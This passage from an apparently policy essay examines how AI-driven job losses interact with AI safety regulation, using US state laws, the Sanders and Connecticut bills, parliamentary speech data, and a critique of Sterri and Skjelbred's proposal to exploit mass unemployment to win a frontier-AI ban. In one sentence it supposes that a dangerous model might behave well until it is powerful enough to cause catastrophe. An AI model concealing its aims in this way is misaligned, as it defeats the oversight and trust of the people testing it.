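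Voters and local governments have limited data centres much more often, though mostly for reasons other than fear of losing work to AI. Job fears were only part of the case for the national moratorium that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed.

Job fears have contributed less to AI safety regulation than to other AI rules. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the companies that train the most advanced models. Most of the layoffs that employers have attributed to AI came later. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent safety audits of these companies, as Representative Lori Trahan notes. In summer 2026, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on safety and transparency. She now wants to strengthen it by placing independent evaluators inside the largest developers, requiring reports of near misses, and letting the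 government pause a model if its developer hasn't dealt with a catastrophic risk.

### Whether job rules crowd out safety rules

All three states with disclosure rules on jobs also regulate frontier developers, so acting on jobs evidently didn't stop them from acting on safety. Democrats govern all three, so the overlap may only reflect a general willingness to regulate business.

Parliamentary debates allow a broader test. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the speeches that linked the technology to work. The model agreed with a human coder about 98% of the time on whether a speech was relevant. The share of speeches that matched the search rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the proportion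 of those that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures separates the two kinds of speech:

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI without a link to work | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Talk about AI and work tripled, and other talk about AI grew by about 30%. If concern about jobs were crowding out other AI topics, that other talk should have shrunk. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because the other talk includes everything from deepfakes to military drones.

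The job rules that have passed, such as adding a question to a layoff notice, also take too little money and legislative time to test crowding out properly. Suppose instead that unemployment passed 8.5% and three million people each drew an extra 26 weeks of benefit at $450 a week. That would cost about $35 billion, and congressional leaders might spend months negotiating over how to pay for it. Safety bills usually go to different committees from unemployment benefits, so work on them could continue, but they would still have to compete for floor votes in each chamber and for party leaders' attention. The strongest test of crowding out will therefore come only if AI, or an ordinary recession, puts many more people out of work.

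### Politicians and unions that join the two causes

Connecticut addressed both layoffs and catastrophic AI risks in one law in May 2026. The law includes a layoff disclosure requirement and bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), an April analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, gives the example of a risk of materially contributing to 50 or more deaths. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections in the law, which also covers companion chatbots, social media and automated hiring decisions.

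Both provisions are modest. One lets a developer's employees report a danger but doesn't require the developer to test its models, and the other requires employers to disclose layoffs but doesn't prevent them. Legislators could also have supported such a broad law for other reasons, such as protecting children from chatbots. Connecticut is therefore good evidence that the two causes can be combined in one bill, but weak evidence that unions and safety groups worked together to pass it.

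In California the two causes have advanced separately. The state's labour federation sponsored the disclosure bill, one of four bills on AI at work that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. A year earlier he had signed the frontier AI law, which had a different author. According to Trahan, California will soon also certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier developers.

Sanders has done the most to connect the two causes in Congress. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade (Chueri and Törnberg). On 2 December 2026 he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, though his declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). By then his main concern was human survival, and job security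 was one of several other reasons to act, according to Giella (2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). His bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause work on other advanced systems until safeguards exist (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*). He plans to reintroduce it in 2027 (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*).

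Sanders's change of emphasis suggests that concern about jobs can lead a politician to support AI safety regulation. But safety could then crowd out jobs as a political priority, and a ban on superintelligence would not help an accountant whose employer has already replaced her with existing software.

Other members of Congress support both causes but keep them in separate bills. In 2025, Hawley, who co-wrote the layoff-reporting bill, also joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in introducing a bill that would require federal testing of advanced AI systems. Trahan writes that Americans want to know whether their jobs will still exist in five years, but the first law she asks Congress to pass would address catastrophic risk.

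Unions mostly want control over AI at work. The AFL-CIO has called for guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts caused by AI, and for bans on automating hiring, firing and discipline. National Nurses United wants employers to get union approval for any technology that affects patient care. In May 2026, after the NewsGuild won an arbitration case, the owner of Politico had to shut down two AI tools that were publishing error-filled reports, according to Garekar. Nurses and journalists can present such limits as protecting both their jobs and the people they serve. But a hospital could stop using an AI system without affecting whether its developer trains a more dangerous one.

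Unions and safety groups have had a clearer common interest in stopping Congress from overriding state laws. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 threatened state rules on both workplaces and frontier developers, so each group had its own reason to oppose it. Such an alliance may be easier to hold together than one for a new law, because its members don't have to agree on what the states should do.

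In many countries, a coalition of workers and safety advocates might struggle to extend beyond the left. Chueri and Törnberg estimate that radical-left politicians called AI a threat in roughly nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view of what it means for work. Radical-right and conservative politicians mostly called it an opportunity, although workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. In speeches that called AI a threat, politicians mostly proposed regulation or restriction, but these categories include limits on workplace surveillance, robot taxes and a greater say for workers, most of which are job-protection rules.

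### Whether compensation would calm the anger

Some supporters of compensation hope it will help AI development continue. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's bill by saying that the country can't leave workers behind if it wants to "win the global AI competition", according to a collection of endorsements from Kelly's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised the bill as a way to earn workers' trust. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, also supported it but argued that innovation and safety go together and that both need regulation. Compensation can therefore attract both people who want AI to advance quickly and people who want more rules.

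*Why do we need social singularity?* makes the opposite prediction. It argues that if governments do not respond to large-scale displacement of workers with redistribution, protected roles or similar measures, organised groups may form against AI companies and the people who depend on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper mainly about the security risks of advanced AI, treats automation as a threat to political stability. It warns that existing safety nets are poorly suited to job losses in many industries at once, and suggests a value-added tax on AI services with rebates to the public.

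No large compensation programme for AI job losses has passed, so how one would affect public anger is unknown. Presidents lost fewer votes over trade in places where more displaced workers received assistance, which suggests that compensation calms people. But in Anelli's experiment, workers who watched AI do their own tasks wanted limits on technology rather than more redistribution. Compensation might therefore reduce the hardship of losing a job without reducing demands to prevent further layoffs.

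Compensation has also been rare in parliamentary debate. Chueri and Törnberg found that it made up only 2.3% of the responses to AI's effects on work, compared with 55.2% for promoting and investing in AI, 21.8% for regulation or restriction and 20.6% for training. Their data ended before the bills from Wyden and Kelly, and they counted training separately from compensation, although both senators combine it with income support. Still, governments won't necessarily respond to displacement by compensating people.

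Funding compensation from AI profits could also create the dependence on AI companies that Drago and Laine warn about. For example, a public fund that owned half of every AI company would lose money if Congress banned superintelligence, as Sanders also proposes. The government could use its shares to demand more testing, but officials who rely on the fund to pay for popular programmes might be reluctant to do anything that would lower its value.

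### The argument for using mass displacement to ban frontier AI

People who want to stop frontier AI might have a reason to oppose compensation if it calms anger. The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred explore this reasoning in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They begin with the idea in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) that campaigners could use the alarm after an AI accident to win a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are too unreliable for this. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous model might behave well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

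Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that it could lead workers around the world to demand a freeze on AI, which would also protect humanity from more powerful systems. Unions would be obvious allies, and small businesses and even employers' organisations might join them if AI threatened their finances. These groups have many more members than AI safety organisations but little reason to join debates about extinction.

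This strategy requires job losses to be sudden. If people lose work gradually, the economy has time to create other jobs and politicians can quiet dissent with small concessions. Workers must also see themselves as victims of the same outside shock. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that, after a slow transition, people would instead blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Finally, AI must spread through the economy before it can threaten humanity, or the backlash will come too late.

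Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation. They might also oppose labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income, because "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". This would put them in conflict with the unions they hope to recruit. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that people who did nothing to prevent automation would have little credibility leading a workers' revolt. They suggest that some campaigners could push for automation while others organised the reaction, but admit that the plan might be self-defeating if it became public.

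### Objections to the strategy

Job losses may come too late to build support for rules against dangerous AI, because developers can build a dangerous model before employers have widely adopted the previous one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not pay for ever more expensive models unless earlier ones make money, so companies must release products along the way. That is plausible, but a company can earn a lot from tools that help people work and don't cause mass layoffs. In 2026 the heads of leading developers were already warning of a threat to society's existence while US unemployment was only 4%. If those warnings are right, the danger could arrive before mass unemployment does.

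The job losses so far are also the gradual kind that Sterri and Skjelbred expect to divide workers. Employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and a graduate who receives fifty rejections can easily conclude that she chose the wrong degree. But Sterri and Skjelbred also say that a well-founded expectation of mass automation could be enough to mobilise people, so a movement might form before the layoffs, though widespread fear in 2026 had not yet produced one.

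Sterri and Skjelbred accept that mass unemployment might make AI more dangerous in other ways, by leaving more skilled people willing to misuse it, strengthening authoritarian movements and increasing the risk of war. But they argue that trying to prevent automation would probably fail, and might be worse if it succeeded. Investors could keep funding research during a ban on the use of AI, then release far more capable systems all at once when the ban ended. They also think automation could safely speed up, because businesses have adopted AI slowly.

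Evidence from trade makes the authoritarian risk hard to dismiss, since regions exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the radical right. Radical-right parties also tend to favour AI adoption, according to Chueri and Törnberg. A government that came to power through anger over jobs could therefore restrict immigration without regulating frontier AI.

The strategy is also ethically doubtful because it lets people come to serious harm in order to win their support. Sterri and Skjelbred concede this but consider it less bad than letting accidents happen. They argue that society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But this doesn't justify a campaigner who opposes help for those workers so that they become angrier. The campaigner also hopes to freeze the technology, which would prevent many of those long-run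 benefits.

Cappelen and colleagues raised further doubts in their December 2025 reply. They stressed that they want campaigners to respond to accidents, not cause them. They also knew of no good example of workers permanently stopping automation across an industry, since unrest has usually only delayed it. The Luddites, for example, failed to keep machines out of England's textile industry. New Jersey is a partial exception because it still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol, under a law inspired partly by fears of automation.

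The New Jersey law bans a use of technology but allows research into better petrol pumps. The dockworkers and writers who won limits on automation also restricted what their employers could do. Workers worried about their jobs have the strongest reason to ask for limits on use, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a ban on use would let dangerous research continue. Their strategy works only if workers also demand a ban on research.

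A movement would also need to succeed in several countries at once. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions to coordinate across borders, and they expect workers in countries where AI spreads later to anticipate the disruption. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because angry American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and a country that refuses to join a ban could gain a large economic lead. China's only legal trade-union federation answers to the Communist Party, which makes an independent workers' campaign there especially unlikely.

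Cappelen and colleagues add that faster automation makes AI harder to remove once businesses depend on it. They are unsure whether this effect would outweigh the extra public support for a ban, and they don't know how to test the argument.

### How fast and how visibly jobs disappear

The same number of lost jobs can produce very different politics depending on how quickly they go. Suppose that AI eliminates the jobs of 6% of the workforce, that unemployment starts at 4%, and that everyone who loses a job takes a year to find another:

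| | All in one year | Spread evenly over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs | 6% | 6% in total, or 1% a year |
| Highest unemployment rate | 10% | 5% |
| Wyden's 52 weeks of benefit | Available | Not available |

In practice the gap would probably be wider, because it takes longer to find work when many other people are looking.

A sudden loss of jobs would make crowding out more likely, since Congress would have to deal with an emergency. It would also give workers and safety advocates a shared grievance against AI companies, which could strengthen an alliance between them. But a sudden shock is also the most likely to lead to compensation. When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, Congress quickly added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. If it responded to AI job losses in a similar way, the anger that Sterri and Skjelbred want to use could weaken before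 anyone had organised a movement.

A slow loss of jobs leaves legislators more time for safety bills but gives them less reason to act on jobs. Unemployment insurance is also poorly suited to it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth explains in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that the system replaces lost wages for a limited time and was not meant to carry workers through a major change in the economy. A graduate who has never held a job generally can't claim it. Compensation designed around layoffs might therefore do little to calm the people AI has most clearly affected so far.

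How visible AI job losses are depends partly on the disclosure rules. If California's quarterly reports attribute thousands of layoffs to AI, unions will have official numbers to use against employers and developers. If the reports show almost none, as New York's notices did in their first year, companies can cite them as evidence that there is no problem. The notices come only from employers that dismiss many people at once, and Connecticut's rule relies on a federal law that applies to firms with at least 100 employees. A company that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to file a notice. California's study of hiring could reveal some of these missing jobs, but probably not which company would have offered them or who would have been hired.
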